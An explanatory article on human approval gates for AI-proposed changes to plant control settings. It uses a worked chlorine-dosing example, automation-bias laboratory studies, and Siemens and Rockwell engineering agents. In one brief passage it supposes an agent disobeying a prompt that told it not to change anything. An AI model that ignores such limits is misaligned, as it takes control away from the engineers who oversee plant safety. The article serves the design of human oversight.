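# Human approval gates for AI-proposed changes to industrial control settings

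## What does an approval gate do, and what is the approver deciding?

An approval gate is a step at which a plant's control system holds back a proposed change until an authorised person, the approver, accepts it. Water works, chemical plants and power stations run on thousands of settings, which operators and engineers adjust every day for good reasons. A bad adjustment can spoil a product, wreck a machine or send unsafe water into the mains. AI systems now propose some of these changes after reading plant data or controller programs, and an approval gate is the usual safeguard against bad proposals.

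How much an approval gate improves safety depends on whether the approver can tell a wrong proposal from a sound one. Here, a wrong proposal is one that a competent person who knew all the relevant plant facts would reject. An approver at a screen seldom knows all of those facts, so even a competent approver can accept a wrong proposal.

### Setpoints and control configuration

A controller is a computer that compares a measurement with a target, called the setpoint, and adjusts equipment to bring the measurement to that target. In a waterworks, a controller might read the chlorine level in the treated water and speed up or slow down a dosing pump until the level matches the setpoint. The control configuration is everything besides the setpoint that determines how the controller behaves: the tuning parameters that govern how sharply it reacts, the limits at which alarms sound, the operating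 modes (such as automatic or manual), and the program logic, such as a rule that keeps a pump off while its inlet valve is shut.

An operator changes a setpoint by typing a number. The decision usually takes minutes because it concerns one value and the measurement starts to respond soon afterwards. A logic change can take days. An engineer edits the program, a colleague reviews the edit, and they test it on an emulated controller or wait for a shutdown. The plant's management of change (MOC) procedure, the formal process for reviewing and recording alterations, may require more signatures. The longer review is justified because a logic reviewer has to consider the plant's current state, as a setpoint reviewer does, and also conditions the plant may not meet for months.

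A small conveyor program shows how one fault can be obvious in operation while another stays hidden. For the test project in Antomatix's *Siemens Eigen Engineering Agent*, an automation blogger deliberately wrote `Start AND Stop` where the motor needed `Start AND NOT Stop`. The missing `NOT` keeps the conveyor from starting, so somebody notices the same day. The blogger also left an overload signal unused, which means the program does nothing if the motor overloads. The conveyor otherwise starts, runs and stops normally, so watching it for an hour would not reveal the gap.

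Quick decisions can be dangerous too, though, and a single number is enough to show it.

### A chlorine setpoint

At a hypothetical water works, an AI system proposes lowering the chlorine setpoint from 1.2 to 0.8 milligrams per litre (mg/L), which would reduce chemical use. The control system permits any value from 0.5 to 2.0 mg/L, so 0.8 looks unremarkable.

Chlorine needs time to kill microbes. Engineers therefore judge disinfection by concentration multiplied by contact time, in mg·min/L, and they estimate the time from the tank that the water passes through:

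contact time = tank volume × baffling factor ÷ flow

The baffling factor is a number between 0 and 1 that accounts for water taking short cuts through the tank. The AI system uses a volume of 500 m³, a baffling factor of 0.5 and a flow of 250 m³ per hour. That gives a contact time of 500 × 0.5 ÷ 250 = 1 hour, and 60 minutes at 0.8 mg/L gives 48 mg·min/L. In this example the works has to reach 30 mg·min/L, so the proposal passes by 18. Real requirements vary with the temperature and acidity of the water and with the target organism.

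But a repair crew has isolated half the tank, leaving only 250 m³ in service. If the baffling factor stays the same, the true contact time is 30 minutes. The product at the new setpoint is then 24, and the works would send out under-disinfected water. At the present setpoint the product is 36, which still passes.

| Chlorine setpoint | Whole tank in service (60 min) | Half the tank isolated (30 min) |
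|---|---|---|
| 1.2 mg/L (present) | 72 mg·min/L | 36 mg·min/L |
| 0.8 mg/L (proposed) | 48 mg·min/L | 24 mg·min/L |

The AI system's arithmetic is correct, so an approver who checked it line by line would find no mistake. The error is in one input, the 500 m³, which is wrong only during the repair. The permitted range doesn't catch this error. With the whole tank in service, the lowest permitted setpoint of 0.5 mg/L gives exactly 30, so the range protects the public on a normal day. With half the tank isolated, the setpoint must be at least 1.0 mg/L to pass, but the control system will still accept anything down to 0.5 mg/L.

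### From proposal to reversal

An approval gate begins with a proposal that states, at a minimum, the setting, its present value and the new one. A more useful proposal also includes the reason for the change and the facts behind it, which in the water works would be the tank volume and the flow. If the AI system uses the volume in its calculation but leaves it out of the proposal, no reviewer can object to it.

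Next, software can automatically check that the value is within the permitted range, that the AI system is allowed to change this setting, and that the step is no larger than the plant allows at one time. It can also test the change on a simulated plant. Rockwell Automation, an American maker of control equipment, announced a demonstration of this kind for the Hannover Messe trade fair, combining AI agents with validation on a digital twin, a working software copy of the equipment. Such checks take little effort to run and are applied consistently, but they cover only what someone thought to build into them. A check that recalculates contact time from the same stored 500 m³ will return the same 48 and pass the proposal again. The approver may then mistake the two matching numbers for independent evidence, even though they have a common source.

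The system then presents the proposal to the approver, who can approve it, reject it, or hold it while somebody gets more information, for example by phoning the maintenance supervisor. Some gates might also let the approver amend the value, which in effect creates a new proposal that has not been through the checks. In the example, an approver who enters 0.9 as a compromise has still chosen a value that fails, at 27.

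After approval, the system writes the change to the controller. It may write something other than what the approver saw, or it may write the approved change too late. For example, if an hour passes between the decision and the write, the crew may have isolated the tank. A well-designed gate therefore checks just before writing that the conditions behind the approval still hold, and lets the approval lapse if they don't.

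Checking the result means reading the value back and watching how the plant responds. In the water works example, the controller would report a setpoint of 0.8, the chlorine analyser would settle at 0.8, and every trend on the screen would look as it should. This would confirm that the controller was doing what the approver asked. It would not show whether the approver had asked for the right thing, because no instrument in the example measures contact time.

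Reversal is the last step, and it takes more preparation than clicking undo in office software. Rockwell Automation's *Undo and Redo project edits*, a manual page for its controller programming tool FactoryTalk Design Studio, states that undo and redo do not cover actions taken on an online tab. Importing certain files or restoring an earlier version also clears the undo history. To reverse a change reliably, a plant has to store the old values before the write and treat restoring them as a change in its own right. Even then, it recovers only the setting, so re-entering 1.2 at noon does not affect the water that left the tank that morning.

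By the time a proposal reaches the approver, software has usually done the checks that can be automated. The approver mostly has to decide whether the plant's current state matches what the proposal assumes. TechTarget, a technology publisher, lists a similar question for buyers of industrial AI, asking what happens if the agent has stale or incomplete data. It also notes that an agent may need maintenance schedules and open work orders to do useful work. The isolated half of the tank would appear in an open work order, so connecting the AI system to those records might have prevented this particular proposal. But the records would not show a valve that a fitter closed without telling anyone. For facts like that, the plant depends on a person who knows them or knows whom to ask.

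### Two rates for judging a gate

A gate can fail by letting a wrong proposal through and by stopping a sound one. Two rates capture this:

unsafe approval rate = wrong proposals approved ÷ all wrong proposals

legitimate approval rate = sound proposals approved ÷ all sound proposals

The value of an approval gate depends on the gap between its legitimate approval rate and its unsafe approval rate, because either rate alone is easy to make perfect. An approver who rejects everything has an unsafe approval rate of zero, but also a legitimate approval rate of zero, so the plant gets no benefit from the AI system's proposals. An approver who approves everything, perhaps out of automation bias (the tendency to accept a machine's output instead of checking it oneself), has a rate of 100% on both. Tossing a coin gives about 50% on both. In each case the two rates are equal because the decision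 doesn't depend on whether the proposal is safe.

Suppose that 20 of 200 proposals are wrong and 180 are sound. An approver lets through 4 of the wrong ones (20%) and 171 of the sound ones (95%). After a scare, the same approver becomes stricter and lets through 2 wrong ones (10%) and 126 sound ones (70%). The unsafe approval rate has halved, but the approver now turns away 45 more sound changes and has not necessarily become any better at telling the two kinds apart. Reporting only the unsafe approval rate would leave this out. A better gate approves fewer wrong proposals and more sound ones, or at least improves one rate without worsening the other. That normally takes better information, such as a line on the screen showing the tank volume now in service.

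Rejecting a sound proposal isn't always the cautious choice, either. Suppose half the tank is still out of service and demand pushes the flow up to 350 m³ per hour. Contact time falls to about 21 minutes, and the present setpoint of 1.2 mg/L now gives less than 26 mg·min/L. If the AI system proposes 1.6 mg/L, which gives about 34 mg·min/L, an approver who rejects it out of general suspicion leaves the town with worse water. "When in doubt, reject" is therefore a weaker rule than it sounds, because it relies on the present setting being safe, and an unsafe setting may be the reason for the proposal.

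Both rates differ from the plant's accident record. In the first set of numbers, the approver accepted 175 changes, of which 4 were wrong, a little over 2%. If the AI system improved until only 2 proposals in 200 were wrong, and the approver performed exactly as before, fewer than one wrong change per 200 proposals would get through on average, and the plant might run for months without one. Its managers could easily credit the gate, but the approver would still be passing one wrong proposal in five, and the improvement would be due entirely to the AI system. Luck can also make a gate look better than it is. Lowering the chlorine with half the tank isolated is a wrong change even if nobody falls ill.

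### What Siemens and Rockwell describe

The two best-documented recent products come from the makers of the controllers. Both are mainly engineering tools for writing and testing control configuration, and neither company presents its product as a way to adjust setpoints at a running water works. Their users therefore do the slower kind of review, which concerns logic.

Siemens launched its Eigen Engineering Agent at Hannover Messe on 20 April 2026, according to the engineering magazine Tech Briefs. The agent connects to TIA Portal, the program in which engineers configure Siemens equipment. It builds operator screens, sets up devices and writes code for programmable logic controllers (PLCs), the rugged computers that run much factory machinery. Siemens says in its launch release that the agent breaks a task into steps, carries them out, evaluates its own work against the project's requirements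 and repeats the process until the work is "ready for review". Siemens adds in *10 ways Industrial AI is changing how engineers work* that engineers now review output instead of building from scratch.

Siemens does foresee a human reviewer, but it is much less clear what that reviewer does. The most concrete account is a workflow diagram for code generation, in which an engineer prompts the assistant, reviews the generated code and then imports it into the project. Import is a sensible place for a gate, but the diagram does not show whether the software blocks unreviewed code, whether the reviewer sees a comparison with the old code, or whether anyone besides the person who typed the prompt has to agree. For drives, the units that control motor speed, Siemens' product page *Eigen Engineering Agent* lists reading and writing parameters and automatic configuration from a spreadsheet. The page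 describes no step at which a person confirms the values, but Siemens documents installation and configuration separately, and a product can contain controls that its marketing leaves out.

The blogger at Antomatix reports a firmer warning from Siemens itself, which says it cannot guarantee the correctness of AI-generated PLC code and tells engineers to check the results. This is second-hand, but a careful manufacturer would be expected to give such a warning. It is hard to reconcile with Siemens Xcelerator Community's *Meet Eigen Engineering Agent* (2026), a post on the company's own forum that includes the promise "No manual rework". The blogger's test also shows how informal a gate can be. He or she told the agent to investigate the planted fault without changing anything yet, and permitted the repair only after the diagnosis. The only barrier was a sentence in the prompt, which works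 only if the user remembers to type it and the agent complies. A gate in the sense used here would block the write even if the user forgot or the agent disobeyed.

Another difficulty is who is fit to review the code. Siemens' earlier assistant, Engineering Copilot TIA, already altered projects on its own. Users could switch its capabilities on or off, according to Automation World's *Siemens Demonstrates Generative AI Copilot to Automate Engineering Tasks*, but that choice involves little judgment of any particular change. In the webinar *Engineering Copilot TIA*, Isoketo (2026) told customers that they had "No need to be proficient in SCL", the text language in which the assistant writes PLC code, and offered the tool as help with the shortage of skilled automation engineers. He may be right on both points about writing code, but a reviewer who cannot read SCL can judge the code only by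 running it, and the same assistant offers to write the tests. If the code is based on a wrong interpretation of what the machine should do, the tests may well be based on it too.

The number of changes also adds to the approver's work. A Siemens product manager told Tech Briefs that a user could have the agent rename switches across more than a hundred devices with one instruction. Renaming is fairly harmless if every reference is updated to match, but the reviewer still has a hundred changes to check and could easily miss one that did more than rename a switch.

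Rockwell Automation (2026) announced a newer product, FactoryTalk Conductor, in October, with a preview planned for its Automation Fair in Boston and commercial release for the first quarter of 2027. Users describe an engineering task in ordinary language, and the platform coordinates several AI agents and programs to carry it out. At launch it is due to work with Studio 5000 Logix Designer, which engineers use to program Rockwell controllers, and with the company's emulation and simulation software, which would be an obvious place to run a gate's automatic checks. Customers will also be able to add their own agents. The announcement does not describe an approval step.

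A day later, in a passage on what it envisions, Rockwell Automation (2026) wrote that engineers would remain responsible for "oversight, validation and critical decisions". The statement doesn't describe how they would exercise that responsibility, including what information they would have on screen for making decisions.

In December, Rockwell Automation (2026) described a demonstration in which an agent writes PLC code inside a closed software environment called OpenShell. The agent gets only the access it needs for an approved task. OpenShell can block and record attempts to reach other files, systems or networks, and the agent cannot easily override these limits because they are enforced from outside it. This is good security engineering, but it is not an approval gate. The approval covers a task and the access that goes with it, and the company does not explain who gives it or whether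 anyone must then approve the resulting code. In the water works, an AI system with permission to adjust the chlorine setpoint could write 0.8 without exceeding its access.

The fullest description of human review at the fair comes from a press report in iProUP, a Spanish-language business site. According to the report, engineers are to review the agents' proposed controller changes and test them in simulation before production. Exhibitors at the fair agreed that engineers must also consider the real conditions and weigh the consequences before authorising each change. This is very nearly the right specification for an approver, but it covers only what engineers should do and leaves open how the software would help them learn what the real conditions are.

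In these documents, neither Siemens nor Rockwell reports how often engineers approved a faulty change during review or rejected a good one. The figures they do publish measure other things. After a pilot with more than 100 companies in 19 countries, Siemens claims that work is two to five times faster and "solution quality" is up to 80% higher, but its release does not define that quality measure. In Rockwell's survey of 1,560 manufacturing leaders, as reported by iProUP, 34% of operations already use AI, a figure that covers far more than control changes.

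## Why do people approve wrong proposals?

The evidence on why people approve wrong proposals comes from laboratory studies, mostly of students. Psychologists usually call the problem automation bias. But a wrong proposal can pass an approval gate for three different reasons, and a remedy for one may not address the others.

In the earlier chlorine example, where half the tank is isolated, the operator may approve the proposal for any of three reasons, and the log would record the same approval in each case. The screen may not mention the repair. It may link to a list of open work orders that the operator doesn't open. Or the operator may open the list and look straight at the line about the tank without registering it.

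If the repair isn't on the screen, the operator can check all the information available and still be wrong, so the plant has to supply the missing fact or put the operator in touch with someone who knows it. If the operator could have opened the list of work orders but didn't, the plant has to make checking easier or harder to skip. If the operator looked at the list but didn't take it in, a rule requiring operators to open it would not have helped.

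When people approve a wrong proposal because they lack the deciding fact, the mistake hardly needs an experiment to explain it. Experimenters have mostly studied people who had that fact available and followed the machine anyway.

### Wrong diagnoses in a simulated life-support plant

The closest laboratory match to an approval gate is AutoCAMS, a simulation of the system that keeps the air in a space capsule breathable. The system regulates oxygen, pressure, carbon dioxide, temperature and humidity automatically until a fault occurs, such as a leaking or stuck valve. An alarm then comes on, and the operator has to identify the failed part and order the right repair. An automated aid offers a diagnosis. The aid isn't a modern AI system and it proposes repairs instead of new settings, but the operator, much like an approver, has to choose between accepting the machine's answer and checking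 the system first.

AutoCAMS also lets researchers see which participants checked the system's readings. Tank levels, flows and history graphs stay hidden until the participant clicks on one, and it then appears for ten seconds. The researchers worked out beforehand which readings a person needs to confirm each diagnosis, then calculated the share of these that each participant opened between the alarm and the repair order. The easiest faults took two readings to confirm, while the hardest also took two test interventions in the system because two different faults could produce the same readings.

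Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch (2012), in *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids*, report two experiments with this simulation. In the first, 56 engineering students spent one long session learning to find faults by hand and came back another day for the test. Fourteen of them worked without an aid, and the other 42 were split into three groups of 14, each with a different aid. The first group's aid gave only a diagnosis, the second's also listed the actions to take, and the third's carried out the whole repair once the student confirmed it, which is very nearly an approval gate. Everyone also had to record the carbon dioxide level every minute and respond to an icon that appeared at random, so nobody could give the diagnosis their full attention. The researchers told the aided students that the aid was highly but not perfectly reliable, and explicitly warned them to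 check it.

During the test, the aid diagnosed 18 faults correctly and then got one wrong. Of the 42 students who had the aid, 18 (43%) followed the wrong diagnosis. The fault was not especially hard, since 13 of the 14 students without the aid diagnosed it correctly.

Wrong advice was followed by 6, 7 and 5 students in the three aided groups. The differences were not significant, although groups of 14 are too small to rule out a moderate effect. The type of aid did affect how students checked. Those who only had to confirm took about 21 seconds to order a correct repair, compared with 28 in the other two aided groups. They also skipped more of the test interventions on the hardest faults.

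The aid still helped overall. Students who used it got nearly all of the other 18 faults right, compared with about 91% for those working by hand. Over all 19 faults, aided students made roughly 0.4 errors each and unaided students 1.7. Following the aid's occasional error is arguably acceptable if all errors are about equally serious, but not if the aid's one mistake is the dangerous one.

### Checking without taking it in

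Only 7 of the 18 students who followed the wrong diagnosis had skipped a reading they needed. The other 11 opened every reading they needed, saw values that plainly contradicted the aid, and followed it anyway. Students who caught the error spent longer on the readings that didn't fit, while those who missed it spent no longer on each reading than they had when the aid was right. This suggests that the students who missed it kept checking but had stopped paying attention to what they found, which Manzey and colleagues call "looking-but-not-seeing."

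But a log of clicks can't show what someone was thinking, so in the second experiment the researchers questioned the participants. They gave 88 other engineering students the aid that acts on confirmation. As soon as a student had accepted or refused a final wrong diagnosis, the researchers stopped the simulation and asked what the aid had proposed, which readings the student had opened, and how those readings related to each other. *Misuse of automation*, a conference report by Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey on the same 88 students, adds that only students who had passed a 45-minute test of their fault-finding could take part, so lack of skill is an unlikely explanation for the results.

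Eleven of the 88 accepted the wrong diagnosis. Six had not opened everything they needed. Four had opened everything but gave a wrong or incomplete account of what they had seen. The last one correctly reported the contradictory readings but had followed the aid anyway and could not clearly say why. Of the 77 who rejected the diagnosis, only four had trouble recalling what they had checked.

Three of the four people who gave faulty accounts said that the nitrogen flow had been normal, as the aid's wrong diagnosis implied, when it was in fact much lower. They may never have taken the number in, or they may have read it correctly and then misremembered it to match the diagnosis they had just accepted. The second explanation is less likely because the questions came straight after the decision, but it can't be ruled out, and four people is a very small sample. Either way, a record that an approver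 opened the right page is weak evidence that the approver knows what was on it.

In an earlier AutoCAMS study, far more people followed the aid, mostly because they had not checked its diagnosis. Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey, in *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control*, tested 23 engineering students with an aid that gave a diagnosis and a list of actions. When the aid finally gave a wrong diagnosis, 74% of the students followed it.

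| Experiment | Followed the wrong diagnosis | Had not opened every reading needed | Had opened every reading needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bahner and colleagues | 17 of 23 (74%) | about four in five | about one in five |
| Manzey and colleagues, first experiment | 18 of 42 (43%) | 7 | 11 |
| Manzey and colleagues, second experiment | 11 of 88 (13%) | 6 | 5 |

The rate at which people accepted wrong advice ranged from 13% to 74% across versions of one simulation, so nobody should quote a single figure for it. Some of the spread probably comes from how much people checked. In the study by Bahner and colleagues, students opened on average only 60% of the relevant readings while the aid was working properly. Those who later caught its error had been opening 89%, and those who missed it 49%. In the two later experiments, students opened more than 90% of the necessary readings on average in the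 reported groups, and a larger share of the remaining errors came from students who had opened all of them. A plant that persuades its approvers to open the relevant data would probably see fewer wrong approvals, but a larger share of the remaining ones would come from people who had done the check.

Effort had a small effect too. In the first experiment by Manzey and colleagues, students completed 97.6% of the necessary checks on the easiest faults and 91.1% on the hardest. But nearly all of those checks were mouse clicks. AutoCAMS has no equivalent of finding out whether a crew has isolated half a tank, which may take two phone calls and a wait.

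### What one bad experience changes

The second experiment also tested whether people check more after the aid has been wrong. Half of the 88 students received a wrong diagnosis at the start of the session. At the end, 2 of these 44 students followed the final wrong diagnosis, compared with 9 of the other 44.

The early failure sharply reduced the students' stated trust in the aid, and that trust recovered after about 20 correct diagnoses. They did not check less as their trust returned. In the longer sessions, students who had seen the aid fail opened 97% of the necessary readings while it was working properly, compared with 92% for those who hadn't. This is encouraging for plants because it suggests that approvers can regain trust in an AI system and still check it. But the whole session took about two hours, and the effect may not last through six months of good advice.

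Approvers also need experience with the right kind of failure. Bahner and colleagues let half of their students discover during training that the aid sometimes failed to raise an alarm. In the test, those students checked the plant more often when no alarm was showing, and only 18% of them missed the first fault that the aid failed to announce, compared with 80% of the others. But when the aid gave a wrong diagnosis, they followed it about as often as the other students, because they had learned to distrust only its alarms. Approvers should therefore practise on bad setpoint proposals, since drills with missed alarms may not help them catch those.

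### The formaldehyde plant

Researchers at the Politecnico di Torino and Technological University Dublin have tested a decision aid that is closer to current products than the simpler AutoCAMS aid. They used a simulated control room for a plant that makes formaldehyde from methanol. *Analyzing Operator States and the Impact of AI-Enhanced Decision Support* (Abbas, Amazu and colleagues, 2024) analyses data from 47 chemical-engineering students in two groups. Both groups had written procedures on the screen. One group also had a panel where an AI system gave the likely cause of a disturbance, the steps to take, and the exact value to enter, such as how far to open a nitrogen valve. The student pressed a button to acknowledge the suggestion, then made the change by hand.

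The researchers measured how quickly students reacted and recovered the plant, how closely they followed the operating procedure, where they looked, and their pulse and skin conductance. Students also rated their own workload and awareness of the situation. Those with the AI panel reacted faster, acted more accurately and reported less workload, but they rated their awareness lower and looked at the suggestion more than at the written procedure. The final consequences for the plant were nearly the same in both groups.

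The study by Abbas and colleagues wasn't designed to show whether students accepted wrong suggestions. Its scenarios involved failures in parts of the plant: a pressure controller, a nitrogen valve and a temperature controller. Abbas and colleagues treated the AI system's values as optimal and counted any difference between the suggested value and the one the student entered as the student's error. This is reasonable in a study of whether good advice helps, but a student who rejected a suggestion for a sound reason would have scored worse, so the results can't be used to calculate how often people approve unsafe suggestions.

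*Exploring the Influence of Human System Interfaces* (Amazu, Mietkiewicz and colleagues, 2024), a larger study using the same plant, divided 92 people equally among four arrangements: paper procedures with unranked alarms, paper procedures with alarms ranked by priority, on-screen procedures, and on-screen procedures with the AI panel. The 47 students seem to come from the last two groups. If so, the two papers are not independent evidence. The paper mainly reports ratings of how well each arrangement supported people, and leaves the analysis of actual performance to later work. The group with paper procedures and ranked alarms rated its procedures slightly higher than the other groups rated theirs.

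The research team's informal observations are more useful to an approval-gate designer than the ratings. Amazu, Mietkiewicz and colleagues (2024) report in *Lessons Learnt From Human-In-Loop Experimental Scenarios For Advanced Automation In Process Safety* that many participants who had the AI panel preferred the written procedures, and several did not notice the suggestion straight away. Some tried to follow the procedures and the panel at once, thought that they conflicted, and gave up on the panel. They rejected the advice because it was confusing to use, which lowers the legitimate approval rate without making anyone safer. One participant pressed the emergency shutdown button while trying to close a window, because both buttons were blue. A person could approve a change by mistake in the same way. The observations come without counts, so they show that these problems can happen but not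 how often.

### Wrong advice in medicine

The clearest measurement of both kinds of failure comes from a study of prescribing. In *Automation bias in electronic prescribing*, Lyell, Magrabi and colleagues (2017) asked 120 medical students in the last two years of their degrees to prescribe for nine invented patients on a simulated hospital system. Each list of requested medicines included one that was clearly unsafe for that patient. In some cases, the system correctly warned about the unsafe medicine. In others, it gave no warnings, and the students knew it wasn't checking. In the rest, it missed the unsafe medicine and flagged a safe one instead. The students could consult a standard drug reference on screen throughout. The researchers told them that the warnings were occasionally incorrect, that they should always double-check, and that they should follow the reference if it disagreed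 with the system.

| | No warnings | Correct warnings | Wrong warnings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Student missed the unsafe medicine | 49% | 8% | 78% |
| Student left out a safe medicine* | 7% | 5% | 64% |

*With wrong warnings, this is the medicine that the system had wrongly flagged.

In a gate's terms, the wrong warnings raised the unsafe approval rate from 49% to 78% and cut the legitimate approval rate, for the medicine in question, from 93% to 36%. In the table's first line, the unsafe medicine came up without an alert both when there were no warnings and when there were wrong ones. The main difference was that students who got wrong warnings believed software was looking for errors, and they took the lack of an alert as a sign that there were none. The automatic checks at an approval gate could reassure an approver in the same way. Once the contact-time check has passed the chlorine proposal,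 the operator might search less hard for errors than if there had been no check.

Neither interruptions nor longer lists of medicines made a significant difference. Lyell and colleagues used wrong warnings in a third of the cases, far more than any hospital would tolerate, and their participants were students who had not yet practised as doctors. The error counts also don't separate students who never opened the drug reference from those who opened it but missed the relevant information.

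Wrong advice from an automated aid can mislead even experienced professionals. *New research highlights the risk of automation bias in radiology* (Fischer, 2023) describes a study in which Dratsch and colleagues tested 27 radiologists on mammograms labelled with categories that supposedly came from an AI system. Even experienced radiologists were more likely to misjudge an image when its label was wrong. Manzey and colleagues describe an earlier experiment in which Sarter and Schroeder gave pilots an aid for dealing with ice on the aircraft. When the aid was wrong, pilots did worse than with no aid, although they could feel the aircraft behaving in a way that contradicted it. Their performance suffered more when the aid recommended an action than when it only described the icing.

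None of these studies tested professional plant operators on wrong changes proposed by AI. Operators should catch more of them than the students did, because they know their plant far better than a student knows AutoCAMS after a few hours of training. They are also accountable for the result and usually work in crews, whereas the students decided alone. But an operator may have seen an AI system give good advice for two years, which could make a wrong proposal easier to trust, and no laboratory session reproduces that. The experiments show that trained people with the right data in front of them can accept a wrong answer, but they don't provide a reliable estimate of how often operators would.

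### Why rare errors are hard to refuse

A plant would presumably not keep an AI system whose proposals were often wrong, so approvers will mostly see sound ones, which is bad for vigilance. In visual-search experiments, Wolfe and colleagues found that people miss a target more often when it seldom appears. One explanation is that people who rarely find a target become more willing to decide that nothing is there. The effect may be larger or smaller in a control room, because judging a proposal is harder than searching a picture and the participants had no machine suggesting an answer.

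The AutoCAMS experiments give only weak support for the idea that a longer run of good advice makes people more likely to follow bad advice. In the second experiment, students who had seen 20 correct diagnoses followed the final wrong one no more often than students who had seen five (5 of 44 against 6 of 44). Whether they had ever seen the aid fail mattered much more. Twenty is a short run by industrial standards, but the result suggests that rare errors get approved partly because many approvers have never seen a wrong proposal.

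The rarity of wrong proposals also has a purely arithmetical effect, which occurs even when the approver is attentive. Suppose an AI system makes 1,000 proposals, of which 1% are wrong, and a good approver catches 80% of the wrong ones and rejects only 5% of the sound ones.

wrong proposals rejected = 10 × 0.80 = 8

sound proposals rejected = 990 × 0.05 = 49.5

share of rejections that are correct = 8 ÷ (8 + 49.5) ≈ 14%

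So only about 8 of the 58 rejections are correct. The other 50 proposals were fine, and a colleague may well tell the approver so. Most rejections are mistaken because so few proposals are wrong, not because the approver lacks skill. If 10% of the proposals were wrong, the same person would reject 80 wrong ones and 45 sound ones, and nearly two-thirds of the rejections would be correct. As the AI system improves, a larger share of rejections are mistaken, and rejecting a proposal increasingly feels like a mistake.

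Feedback makes this worse. Rejecting a sound proposal can cause visible waste, such as unnecessary chemical use, but rejecting a wrong one prevents the harm that would have shown it was wrong. The approver may therefore not find out which 8 refusals were right, and an approver who learns from complaints will learn to reject less. The table compares the approver above with a more lenient one, who catches 40% of the wrong proposals and rejects 1% of the sound ones, and with someone who approves everything.

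| Per 1,000 proposals, 10 of them wrong | Strict approver | Lenient approver | Approves everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong proposals approved | 2 | 6 | 10 |
| Sound proposals rejected | 49.5 | 9.9 | 0 |
| Share of rejections that are correct | 14% | 29% | none made |
| Share of all decisions that are correct | 94.9% | 98.4% | 99.0% |

Of the three, the person who approves everything has the highest share of correct decisions. A manager who judged approvers on that share would train them to stop refusing, and the result would be the same as having no gate. Fatigue from too many prompts also makes approvers less likely to refuse.

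Compared with approving everything, the strict approver prevents 8 wrong changes but makes 49.5 needless refusals, or about 6 for each wrong change stopped. Leaving aside the approver's time, this person is still worth having if one wrong change does more harm than six needless refusals. A wrong change to a switch name may well do less harm than that. For the chlorine setpoint, a needless refusal usually uses some extra chemical, while a wrong approval sends under-disinfected water to a town.

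## What should the approval screen show about a change?

An approver needs better information to make fewer mistakes of both kinds, and much of it has to come from the screen. The core of that screen is the change diff, which shows how the proposed settings or logic differ from the current ones. Programmers have long used diffs to review each other's code, but an approver in a control room needs more than a programmer's diff because whether a setting is safe also depends on the plant.

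### Four layers of a setpoint change

For the chlorine proposal, a basic diff would show the name of the setting, its present value of 1.2 mg/L, the proposed value of 0.8 mg/L, the permitted range of 0.5 to 2.0 mg/L, and the live analyser reading, say 1.19 mg/L. Each item can expose a particular problem. The unit and range help an approver spot a misplaced decimal point. The live reading shows whether the controller is holding its present target. A reading of 0.7 against a setpoint of 1.2 would suggest a dosing fault that somebody should investigate before changing the setpoint. This proposal has none of these problems, so the approver would find nothing wrong in this first layer.

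A second layer would list whatever else uses the setting. Suppose the low-chlorine alarm always sounds at 0.3 mg/L below the setpoint. Lowering the setpoint to 0.8 then also lowers the alarm from 0.9 to 0.5. The first layer doesn't show this second change, and the approver might well refuse it. Engineering software for controllers can usually produce such a list, called a cross-reference. The list covers only uses inside the control system, and it doesn't show the isolated half of the tank either.

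The third layer shows the assumptions behind the proposal, with the source and age of each. The table also gives the point at which an error in each assumption alone would make the new setpoint unsafe. The ages are invented for the example.

| Assumption | Value used | Source and age | New setpoint fails if the true value is |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tank volume in service | 500 m³ | Typed in 14 months ago | below 312.5 m³ |
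| Flow | 250 m³ per hour | Flow meter, 1 minute ago | above 400 m³ per hour |
| Baffling factor | 0.5 | Test 3 years ago | below 0.31 |

The last column is easy to calculate. The proposal gives 48 mg·min/L and the works needs 30, so the margin is 48 ÷ 30 = 1.6. The volume or the baffling factor can fall to 1/1.6 of its assumed value, or the flow can rise to 1.6 times its assumed value, before the proposal fails.

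Now the approver can see the mistake. Anyone who knows about the repair will object to "500 m³" at once, and anyone who doesn't can ask the maintenance supervisor a specific question. The ages also help if the approver considers how quickly each fact can change. A three-year-old baffling factor may be fine if nobody has altered the tank, while an hour-old flow reading may be useless during the morning peak.

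An AI system might use dozens of inputs, and a screen that listed them all would make the important one hard to find. The screen should show an assumption if it could plausibly be wrong by more than the margin, since an error that large would change the decision. Tank volume clearly qualifies, because isolating half a tank is ordinary maintenance.

The fourth layer combines the others into a consequence. It could show that the works needs at least 312.5 m³ of tank in service at 0.8 mg/L, but only about 208 m³ at 1.2 mg/L. Half the tank is 250 m³, so under the proposal the works could no longer run safely on half a tank. The approver can judge that consequence without redoing any arithmetic. Predicting a consequence that develops over hours would require a process model.

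This layer should use the form "safe only if", which gives the approver a condition to check. "Disinfection requirement met: 48 against 30" comes from the same calculation but omits the condition, and it would reassure the approver for the same bad reason as a repeated automatic check.

The screen should also show some facts about the change itself. *Adaptive Dynamic Security for Operational Technology Against AI-Powered Attacks* (2026), which concerns automated security measures in plants, proposes defining every permitted action in advance, including the equipment it touches, its operational side effect, its maximum duration and its rollback procedure. By that standard, "increase passive logging on the Cell 2 gateway for 30 minutes" is well defined and "block suspicious traffic" is not. Duration is easy to forget with setpoints. An operator might accept 0.8 mg/L for one afternoon but refuse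 it permanently, and a diff with only the old and new values doesn't show which one is proposed.

### Comparing control programs

The diff programmers use, which compares two text files line by line and marks added or removed lines, works well for controller programs written as text. But many controller programs are drawings. Ladder logic imitates an electrician's wiring diagram, with conditions shown as contacts along a horizontal rung and the output at the end. In a function block diagram, lines connect boxes that each perform an operation.

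The engineering software saves such a drawing in a file that also holds positions, identification numbers and other housekeeping data. Inserting one contact can renumber its neighbours and shift their coordinates, so a text diff may mark dozens of lines for a single real change. If an engineer only tidies the page, the diff may look just as alarming. Some project files aren't text, so a line-by-line tool can't read them.

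A serious change can be tiny. The faulty conveyor program in the Antomatix test lacked one `NOT`. On a ladder diagram, the difference between `Stop` and `NOT Stop` is a single diagonal stroke through a contact.

Comparison tools for controller projects match the elements of two versions and show both in the original notation, usually side by side, with colours marking what was added, removed or changed. A good tool separates changes in layout from changes in behaviour. This takes some care because, in some function block editors, a block's position on the page helps determine when it runs. The better tools also compare items outside the drawing, such as variable definitions, alarm limits and hardware settings.

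The approver also needs to know what the tool is comparing. The latest saved project may not match the program in the controller, for example if a technician made a correction there and never saved it to the project. A diff against the saved file would then not show that the proposal removes the correction. So the tool should compare the proposal with the running program.

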